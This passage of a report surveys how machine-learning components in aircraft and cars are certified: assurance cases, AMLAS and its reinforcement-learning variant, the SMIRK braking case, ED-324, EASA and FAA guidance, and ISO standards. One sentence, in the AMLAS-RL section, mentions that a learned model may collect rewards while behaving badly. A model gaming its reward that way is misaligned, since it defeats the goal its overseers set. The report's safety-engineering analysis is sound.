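Heinzmann and colleagues gave each safety constraint a severity level and checked for violations in simulation, which could help with the risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires. Other papers relied on monitors and backup functions, or recommended redundancy and careful records of each network's weights and versions.

Tambon and colleagues considered these proposals incomplete because they were too high-level or left out parts of the certification process or the trade-offs between techniques. Hardly any included a detailed worked case. However, one of the 14, a study by Gauerhof and colleagues of pedestrian detection at crossings, supplied requirements for two much fuller pieces of work, the AMLAS method and the SMIRK braking system.

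### Claims, context, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. When the subject is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Its main parts are:

- a claim, such as "the detector locates the runway within tolerance in daylight";
- the context in which the claim should hold, such as a particular camera, model version and operational design domain (ODD);
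- an argument for why narrower claims together establish the main one, for instance by taking each lighting condition in turn;
- evidence for the narrowest claims, such as a test report.

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, so a reviewer can find and question them. A diamond marks a part of the argument that still needs development.

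Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide argument templates and a six-stage process for filling them in. They wrote the method at the University of York for supervised models that finish learning before deployment. Their pedestrian examples show how a requirement develops:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides what the surrounding system needs from the learned component. For example, at 50 metres from a crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.
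2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into something measurable, such as a position within 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 93%. It must also set robustness requirements, for instance that the component works for any pose and throughout a stated range of lighting.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data. It then creates one dataset for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification.
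4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select the model with the best trade-off between the requirements.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both. They use data that the developers have never seen, which another team has collected with the aim of breaking the model.
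6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system in operational scenarios and plan for wrong outputs. If the case assumes daylight, for example, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk.

Each stage ends with a piece of argument, and these pieces together form the component's safety case. The method produces 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and logs. This makes it harder to present a robustness score without explaining its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 gives a user little information about performance in rain.

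The method does not cover some difficult claims. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves that argument to the wider safety case. It also does not develop the claims that the test platform represents the operational one and that the mathematical model in a proof represents the trained network. For an aircraft, these claims would need evidence about quantisation and rounding.

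### A version for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so there is no fixed dataset to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Developers also record the reward function, because a model may find a way to collect rewards while behaving badly. They assess sequences of actions because a single action can be hard to judge as safe or unsafe.

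The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out, in at least 60% of missions. It should spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 random missions and 250 that started near the obstacle, and used another 5,000 to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle.

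| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 steps | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met the limits on average but did not meet two of them when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The general tests would not have revealed this problem.

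Even the passing results are weaker than they look. With 500 missions, the 60.8% success rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true rate could be below 60%. The average time in unsafe zones is also the wrong measure for a limit on each mission, because many missions could have spent more than 20 steps there even though the average was 15.51.

The paper also appears to swap two labels in its formal properties. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but then requires state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%. The results suggest that the team checked the right properties and made the mistake only in print. AMLAS calls for a written justification of each translation into formal language, and a reviewer reading one might have noticed the mistake.

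### A short case for the runway detector

A hypothetical assurance case for the runway detector could start with the claim that, on approaches within the ODD, the detector leads the aircraft off the safe approach path no more often than the safety assessment allows. The context would include the ODD, the camera, the frozen model and a monitor that uses satellite navigation. The argument would then depend on eight narrower claims.

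| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The position tolerances are strict enough | Engineering calculations and flight simulation | Whether the requirements describe every kind of runway scene |
| 2. The data represent the ODD | Counts for each combination of conditions, checks of proportions and labels | Conditions that the ODD leaves out |
| 3. The model meets the tolerances on new approaches | Independent test set with a statistical bound | Very rare errors and changes in operating conditions |
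| 4. Sensor noise does not push the position out of tolerance | Proofs around test images and samples of the specified noise | Images far from the test images |
| 5. The model works in the fog and snow that the ODD allows | Real and simulated images at the permitted severities | Whether the simulated weather is realistic |
| 6. The aircraft's computer gives equivalent answers on time | Comparison of outputs and analysis of worst-case execution time | Inputs outside the comparison and interference between processor cores |
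| 7. The aircraft climbs away safely after a dangerous error | Conventional evidence for the monitor and recovery function | Errors too small for satellite navigation to reveal |
| 8. The model has no unintended behaviour within the ODD | None | Anything that nobody thought to test |

Adversarial robustness appears only under claim 4, consistent with Vidot and colleagues' view that it partially addresses the demonstration of the intended function. Explanations and attacks have no row because they mainly help find defects. A saliency map that highlights the grass would be evidence against claim 8, but highlighting the runway would not be enough to establish the claim. Uncertainty estimates could support claim 7, but only if the estimates were themselves backed by evidence.

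A manufacturer can mark claim 8 as undeveloped and rely more on the monitor. The monitor cannot catch small deviations just before touchdown, so the manufacturer could limit the main claim to the approach above 200 feet and require the pilot to see the runway and take over below that height. This makes the case more credible, but the product can no longer land in fog.

### Intent, correctness and acceptability

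DO-178C has a long list of objectives for software development. Tambon and colleagues describe an alternative that the FAA introduced, the Overarching Properties, under which an applicant would have to show only three things:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
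- **Acceptability:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable safety impact.

In the gear-warning example, DO-178C required the team to either write a requirement for the forgotten maintenance branch or delete it. Under the Overarching Properties, the team could keep the branch if they showed that it could not affect safety in flight. An assurance case would be a natural way to present that argument.

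The three properties suit learned models because they do not require tracing each requirement to a line of code. Intent would still be difficult to show for the runway detector, because nobody can completely define "find the runway". Acceptability is also difficult, because engineers cannot separate the weights that the function requires from those it does not. The approach therefore gives an applicant more freedom in choosing evidence, but it does not supply the evidence missing from claim 8.

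Tambon and colleagues add that the properties are harder to enforce without a clear checklist, and in 2021 they saw no sign of wide adoption.

### A complete case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a car simulator. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The code, data and safety case are public.

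SMIRK's radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. An out-of-distribution detector can reject the network's output if the input looks unlike the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the detector does not reject the result, the car brakes at full power.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake without reason, which the driver has no chance to counteract. The table shows the main requirements and the results of the developers' own tests.

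| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.31% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.42%, or 0.012% with the out-of-distribution detector |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.24% |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 cm | 12.7 cm at worst |

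The network alone exceeded the limit on false positives. Adding the out-of-distribution detector cut false positives from 444 to 13 but caused the system to miss 20 more pedestrians. The rates of false positives and missed pedestrians were then both within their limits. Without a combined assessment, someone might have approved the network for its accuracy or the detector for its low false-alarm rate, and overlooked how each affected the other.

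The 13 remaining false positives were images of real pedestrians in which the predicted box overlapped too little with the correct one. Braking for these people would have been right, so a detection scored as an error was not necessarily a hazard.

Only about 4% of the test images within 80 metres had no pedestrian, a weakness that the low overall rate obscures. Nearly all the network's false positives came from these images, and it was wrong on roughly one in ten of them. They showed simple shapes such as cones and spheres, all of which the out-of-distribution detector rejected. The deer, bushes and road signs on a country road may look more like the training data than a sphere does. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limit the validity of negative examples.

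Another weakness is that the team took its 93% limit from an example in AMLAS, whereas Pai derived his limit for missed taxiway signs from a permitted failure rate. A borrowed number is useful for demonstrating the method, but an assessor would want to know why missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable.

For tests of the whole system, the team identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle. It chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values, added 13 with simple shapes, and planned to repeat these with random changes of up to 10%. As with EASA's pairwise coverage of the ODD, these tests could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

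Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle. Its safety case is large even though its operating domain is deliberately minimal. A case for an aircraft camera would have to cover much more varied conditions.

Imrie and colleagues describe a safety case that uses AMLAS for a reinforcement-learning component on a physical vehicle, the small autonomous Quanser QCar. The case's developers applied three of the six AMLAS stages after the component existed, so the case could not guide the component's development from the start.

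### Bias, confidence and judgement

People who write a safety case for their own product begin with the conclusion they hope to reach. This encourages confirmation bias, so they look for supporting evidence and pay less attention to signs of danger. A tidy diagram can make this worse, because a reader may assume the evidence is complete when only the structure is.

AMLAS addresses this with independent verification and test data meant to break the model. For the delivery vehicle, the verification team found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. SMIRK's process was less independent, because the reviewers of its requirements and data specifications came from the same organisations as the paper's authors. A journal provided the outside review of the case itself. An aviation applicant would need more separation, and could also ask a second team to write the strongest possible case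 against approval.

The lack of an overall measure of confidence is harder to address. Suppose an applicant could support each of the first seven runway claims with 95% confidence. If the errors were independent, the probability that all seven claims were true would be about 70%. In practice, a test result may come with a confidence level, but nobody has a comparable figure for whether simulated fog is realistic enough. Inventing one would give false precision, so it is more honest to state the reasons and the remaining doubts. The assessor then has to decide without an overall figure, and may accept a weak argument because no calculation reveals the problem.

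Assessors may also judge the same case differently. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who consider it an open question how to decide that a safety case covers a concern well enough. One assessor might accept cones and spheres as adequate negative examples for SMIRK, while another might demand deer. Adapting methods to one company at a time, as Tambon and colleagues suggest, could increase these differences.

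Shared templates let assessors look for the same claims in every case, and public examples such as SMIRK let them compare their judgements, but neither determines how much evidence is enough. A standard could set minimum evidence for each claim and assurance level, as DO-178C does for structural coverage. Applicants would then need to argue only for what goes beyond that minimum.

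## Standards written for machine learning and their status

Aviation's closest equivalent to such a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and the American engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The committee began with a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which outlines what a new standard would have to provide. A slide deck for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft, so some details may have changed since.

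### The machine-learning constituent

The draft's basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess it as a single entity. For the runway detector, it would include the network, the program that crops and scales each camera image, and the step that converts the network's output into a position. Assessing these together makes sense because a change in the cropping can alter the estimated position as much as a change in the network's weights.

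If the network runs on an FPGA and the image processing on an ordinary processor, the constituent contains two items. If one program does both along with other tasks, the constituent is only part of an item. ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 still apply in both cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new guidance with DO-297, which similarly supplements the existing standards with guidance on shared aircraft computers.

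### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows one V. ED-324 joins two, the first for the trained model and the second for its implementation on the aircraft. For the runway detector, the process would look like this:

1. System engineers assign a function to the constituent. A largely conventional safety assessment determines its assurance level.
2. The team writes the constituent's requirements, such as the position tolerance, and sets out its logical architecture. It then checks that both are correct, complete and suitable.
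3. The team collects and prepares the images and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
4. Developers build, train and optimise the network.
5. The team verifies the datasets, the description of the data processing and the trained network against their requirements, which completes the first V.
6. Engineers implement the described model in software under DO-178C or in hardware under DO-254.
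7. They integrate the items, check that the constituent still performs as the trained model did, and go on to ordinary system tests.

In aviation, "validation" means checking that the requirements are right, which is the second half of step 2, while in machine learning it means tuning a model on a separate dataset. Validation in the aviation sense is harder for a runway detector, because someone has to judge whether the written requirements and the ODD completely describe the task of finding the runway.

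Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers cannot check the items in step 7 separately. For example, the image program might round brightness values down, while the network on the FPGA was trained on values rounded to the nearest level. Each item could pass its own tests, but together they may produce a slightly different position from the one the trained model gives.

### Assurance level C and below

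The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports.

The highest assurance level it covers for aircraft is C, the usual level for a major failure condition. An applicant could use it for a detector whose errors increase the crew's workload, but not for one that could cause a crash by itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied is therefore out of scope.

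A rough calculation supports the limit. The usual target for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and demonstrating it by testing alone takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year could collect that in one year. At level D, where Pai's taxiing example allows one failure per 1,000 hours, a single aircraft could collect enough hours in a year. A catastrophic condition requires about 3 billion hours, so at levels A and B operating experience cannot make up for a weak argument about the model.

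It is unclear whether a monitor could bring a more critical function within the limit. Independent protection can lower the level a component needs, so a level C detector with a level A monitor seems possible. According to the committee's slides, the standard does not apply when the hazard assessment gives a result above item level C. But a hazard assessment grades functions, and engineers assign levels to items only after they have settled the architecture. The final text will need to be clearer, because most proposals for using learned models in critical functions depend on monitors.

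### A publication date that has slipped

In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. It was working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot that had closed in April, and it planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) also invited comments until mid-September from anyone who registered.

The June target passed without publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Three companion reports, with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, have a target date of 30 June 2027. The committee had planned to publish the use cases in the second quarter of 2026. Applicants may therefore have the standard for six months before they see how the committee would apply it. This gap is unfortunate because the earlier surveys found few worked examples.

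### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA has published its own guidance while the industry standard remains unfinished. Its concept papers set out what it expects of applicants, and it turns these expectations into special conditions for individual projects. Issue 02, from March 2024, concentrates on supervised learning in which training is finished before the system enters service.

The central idea is learning assurance. EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, requires planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and "provides sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Among the numbered objectives, LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, LM-06 concerns changes to the model between the training environment and the aircraft,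 and others cover data quality, performance metrics and the software used for training.

For explainability, EASA wants people to receive "understandable, reliable, and relevant information with the appropriate level of detail". A developer can submit a network whose internal logic nobody can fully explain, but EASA then expects additional safety measures in the surrounding system to reduce the remaining risk.

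EASA took the first step from guidance to regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, intended to apply across aviation. AVweb, a trade news site, reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The rules listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling.

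The first proposal covers two of the levels by which EASA classifies AI:

- At Level 1, the system assists people.
- At Level 2, it cooperates with them and may take decisions or actions automatically under their oversight.
- Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA told the training publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model, but they must introduce the new version through a controlled change.

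On 3 June 2026 EASA released its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which goes well beyond the rules EASA has proposed. The paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or stored knowledge) and Level 3. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and calls this the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The table compares the three texts.

| Text | Techniques | Use | Status in early October 2026 |
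|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning before service | Aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C in aircraft | Draft, due on 31 December |
| NPA 2025-07 | Several AI techniques, without learning in service | Levels 1 and 2, with limited criticality at first | Comments closed in March |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3 | Comments closed in August |

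EASA's draft guidance covers controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but there is no matching industry standard yet because the committee writing ED-324 has put the technique off to a second issue.

The European schedule has slipped too. In about 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA planned to issue final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026 and for Level 3 by 2028. EASA still has to issue a second proposal, so it is very unlikely to meet the 2026 date.

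### Who chooses the numbers

In EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the agency suggests asking whether a model fulfils its function "at an appropriate level of performance" and has the required generalisation and robustness properties, but gives no figure for either. EASA also told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators themselves.

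Under LM-04, one applicant might propose a test that limits the gap between measured and true error to 3 percentage points, and another might propose 0.5 points. With the simple Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence, the 3-point limit needs about 2,050 independent test images and the 0.5-point limit about 74,000. Both limits are quantifiable, so the wording of the objective does not determine which is good enough. The applicant has to derive the required limit from the safety assessment, as Pai did for taxiway signs, and persuade EASA to accept it.

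It makes sense to leave the numerical limits open, because a universal accuracy limit would be too strict for some functions and dangerously loose for others. A 10% error rate, for example, has different consequences for a radio transcription than for a runway position. EASA also wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

But DO-178C sets minimum levels of structural coverage regardless of the software's function, and machine learning has no comparable measure. MLEAP found no accepted way to measure whether data are adequate, so EASA could hardly set a threshold for adequacy.

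The ED-324 committee also leaves the applicant and the authority to set the performance threshold a model must meet. Its slides state that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified, possibly with known problems on record, or incorrect and not qualified. A runway detector gets some images wrong, so it can be correct only relative to a requirement that allows errors. If the requirement is 97% accuracy, a detector that reaches 98% passes, and its remaining errors are within specification. The same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds. The standard then controls how developers reach those thresholds.

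*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA bases learning assurance on the operational design domain but gives no further guidance on how to define one. The paper proposes a table format and a procedure for defining one. Without something similar in the standard, two manufacturers could describe the same runway approaches in ways that an assessor cannot easily compare.

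### The FAA and the Issue Paper

The FAA has not yet written detailed rules for machine learning. It prefers to learn from real projects, and when a design raises a new question, it records the agreed answer in an Issue Paper for that project. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 before publishing its roadmap. The roadmap favours starting with low-criticality functions and gaining experience on drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that no longer learn once in service.

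At these meetings, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and to show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table applies the six characteristics to the runway detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the output and the expected output in the data | Limit on the distance from the labelled position |
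| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the operational design domain | A position inside it, a warning outside it |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | Limit on the average error for new approaches |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Limit on the stated uncertainty |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Limit on the shift that sensor noise may cause |
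| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images for every permitted range of distance and visibility |

The FAA leaves these limits to the applicant too. Sensitivity is close to what EASA calls stability. The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than Vidot and colleagues do, to mean the output for inputs outside the operational design domain. If a detector relies on the grass beside the runway and makes a mistake on an ordinary approach, the FAA would count this as error within the intended behaviour. An applicant could therefore satisfy a requirement on unintended behaviour and still have no evidence for the eighth claim in the hypothetical assurance case, that the model has no unexpected behaviour within its domain.

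### Process or product

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to ED-324's emphasis on how developers build the model and would prefer to evaluate the finished model. This disagreement is about what evidence to use, which is a separate question from how prescriptive a standard should be.

The FAA has a strong point, because developers can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor model, and reviewers cannot detect this by inspecting the model's weights.

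Tests of a finished model can also miss problems. A test set assembled from the same airline's flights as the training data can share its gaps, and an assessor would learn this from the data records, not the test score. In its presentation at the FAA's meeting, the committee said the draft sets objectives for the process and also takes a performance-based approach. Whether this works will probably depend on how much weight the final objectives give to measured results.

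EASA has different reservations. It wanted ED-324 in time for its own rulemaking, and it wants the standard to keep covering ground systems and the whole path from data to deployment. The move to December makes the timing problem worse. If EASA completes its rules before the standard appears, applicants may have legal requirements without an agreed industry method for meeting them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that AI is unsuitable for safety systems if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers, which conflicts with Level 2, where a system may decide or act under supervision. Taken literally, the demand for transparency would exclude most deep networks, including the runway detector. EASA could still accept them because it allows compensating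 measures. But the association is right that calling something AI is no reason to require less evidence than for other equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, worry most about having to certify the same product twice. They want both the FAA and EASA to recognise ED-324 and to run joint pilot projects. In the meantime, they advise companies to design learned components to satisfy whichever authority is stricter. According to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), the two agencies have agreed to harmonise approval of advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck functions. The announced commitments do not specifically mention learned models.

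### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It too requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without specifying a number.

An aircraft manufacturer seeking approval for a runway detector meets these requirements through aviation rules, not directly under the Act. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA then turns the requirements into technical specifications, and it presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2. Articles 107 and 109 work in a similar way for road vehicles.

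Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation from the agency, links EASA's ethics objectives to the EU AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. For example, it links the objective on avoiding unfair bias to the article on data governance.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Neither date directly obliges aircraft manufacturers to follow Section 2. That obligation still depends on the aviation rules, which the delay gives EASA more time to finish.

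### Road vehicles and industrial machines

Standards for cars are further ahead. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under the standard, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, select and check data, verify the model, monitor it in use, and present the results as an assurance argument. AMLAS has the same structure.

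For a pedestrian detector, a developer would start with the hazard of a missed pedestrian and derive limits on particular kinds of error from it. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide a universal miss rate, so SMIRK's borrowed limit of 93% would still need a justification. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish before a full international standard is ready. ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw the specification.

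ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers how developers design, verify and validate a whole automated driving system. It replaced a 2020 technical report. A manufacturer could use ISO/PAS 8800 for a camera network and ISO/TS 5083 to argue that the car as a whole drives safely. Like ISO 26262, both are voluntary.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 for machinery and other industrial systems in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. For class II, those standards are not enough, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence. For class III, no such methods are available. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers develop the system or has no effect on safety.

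The classification is helpful because a small decision tree and a large image network raise different problems. An engineer could check the tree's few branches against written requirements and may be able to treat it as class I. The engineer could place the image network in class II only after showing that enough suitable methods exist. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a product to meet.

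Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to change that, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025. A technical specification carries more weight than a technical report but less than a full international standard, so Zhang and Li's comparison with IEC 61508-3 could eventually be repeated against a more specific document.

### What authorities have approved

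The clearest case of an authority accepting evidence for an airborne neural network is a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. For this function, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a compact network. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper for the FAA. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved Issue Paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network got no concession for being only one component of a larger program. They say the project demonstrates that learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes.

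That claim is slightly too strong. An approved Issue Paper shows that the FAA agrees on how Collins can demonstrate compliance, which is an important step, but approval of the finished product is a separate decision that they do not report. The function is also an unusually easy case because the network replaces an existing algorithm. Developers presumably have a reference to check its answers against, as they do for ACAS Xu but not for the runway detector, so the project does little to address the specification problem.

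A second candidate is a system that detects other aircraft. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought the system might be certified early in 2026. The note names neither the manufacturer nor the assurance level. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* studied camera-based traffic detection years earlier, but this does not establish that Daedalean makes this system.

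EASA has not publicly confirmed that approval. Its overview for the September 2026 conference says the industry is exploring AI assistance to aircrew and mentions no certified product. A general paper might leave out such a product, but a first approval would have been an obvious example for an audience of aviation authorities. Since EASA initially accepts no learned components at levels A or B, any early approval would be at level C or below.

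In about 2021, EASA forecast a first approval for 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected formal approvals by the end of 2025. As of early October 2026, the best-supported answer is that a method has been accepted for one level D advisory function, no certification of a learned function in a civil aircraft has been publicly confirmed, and nothing close to level A has been approved.

### Complaints about missing standards

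Several of the surveys' complaints date from before most of these documents. The table compares them with the position in October 2026.

| Complaint | Position now |
|---|---|
| Existing standards have no objectives for data or training (Delseny and colleagues, 2021) | EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 cover both. ED-324 will do so if SAE and EUROCAE publish it |
| No certification method exists for machine-learning software (Tambon and colleagues, 2021) | The FAA and Collins have agreed one for a single level D function. Aviation has no general method |
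| ISO 21448 has no strict criteria for known weaknesses of learned models (Tambon and colleagues, 2021) | ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance, but developers still derive the limits |
| Safety-critical AI has no generally accepted approaches, methods and tools (Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, 2023) | Partly out of date for cars, where ISO has published an approach. Still true for aviation |

The first complaint mostly no longer applies. In 2021, a developer had to work out which labelling and training records an assessor might want. A developer starting today can follow EASA's objectives and expect ED-324 to be similar in many respects, because both use the W-shaped process and learning assurance.

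The second is still largely justified. The agreement with Collins helps the next applicant whose network approximates a known algorithm and only gives advice. But a manufacturer with a camera-based landing system at level A would have to negotiate almost everything with the authority, including what counts as a complete requirement, how rare the system's errors must be and which measurements could show that they are rare enough.
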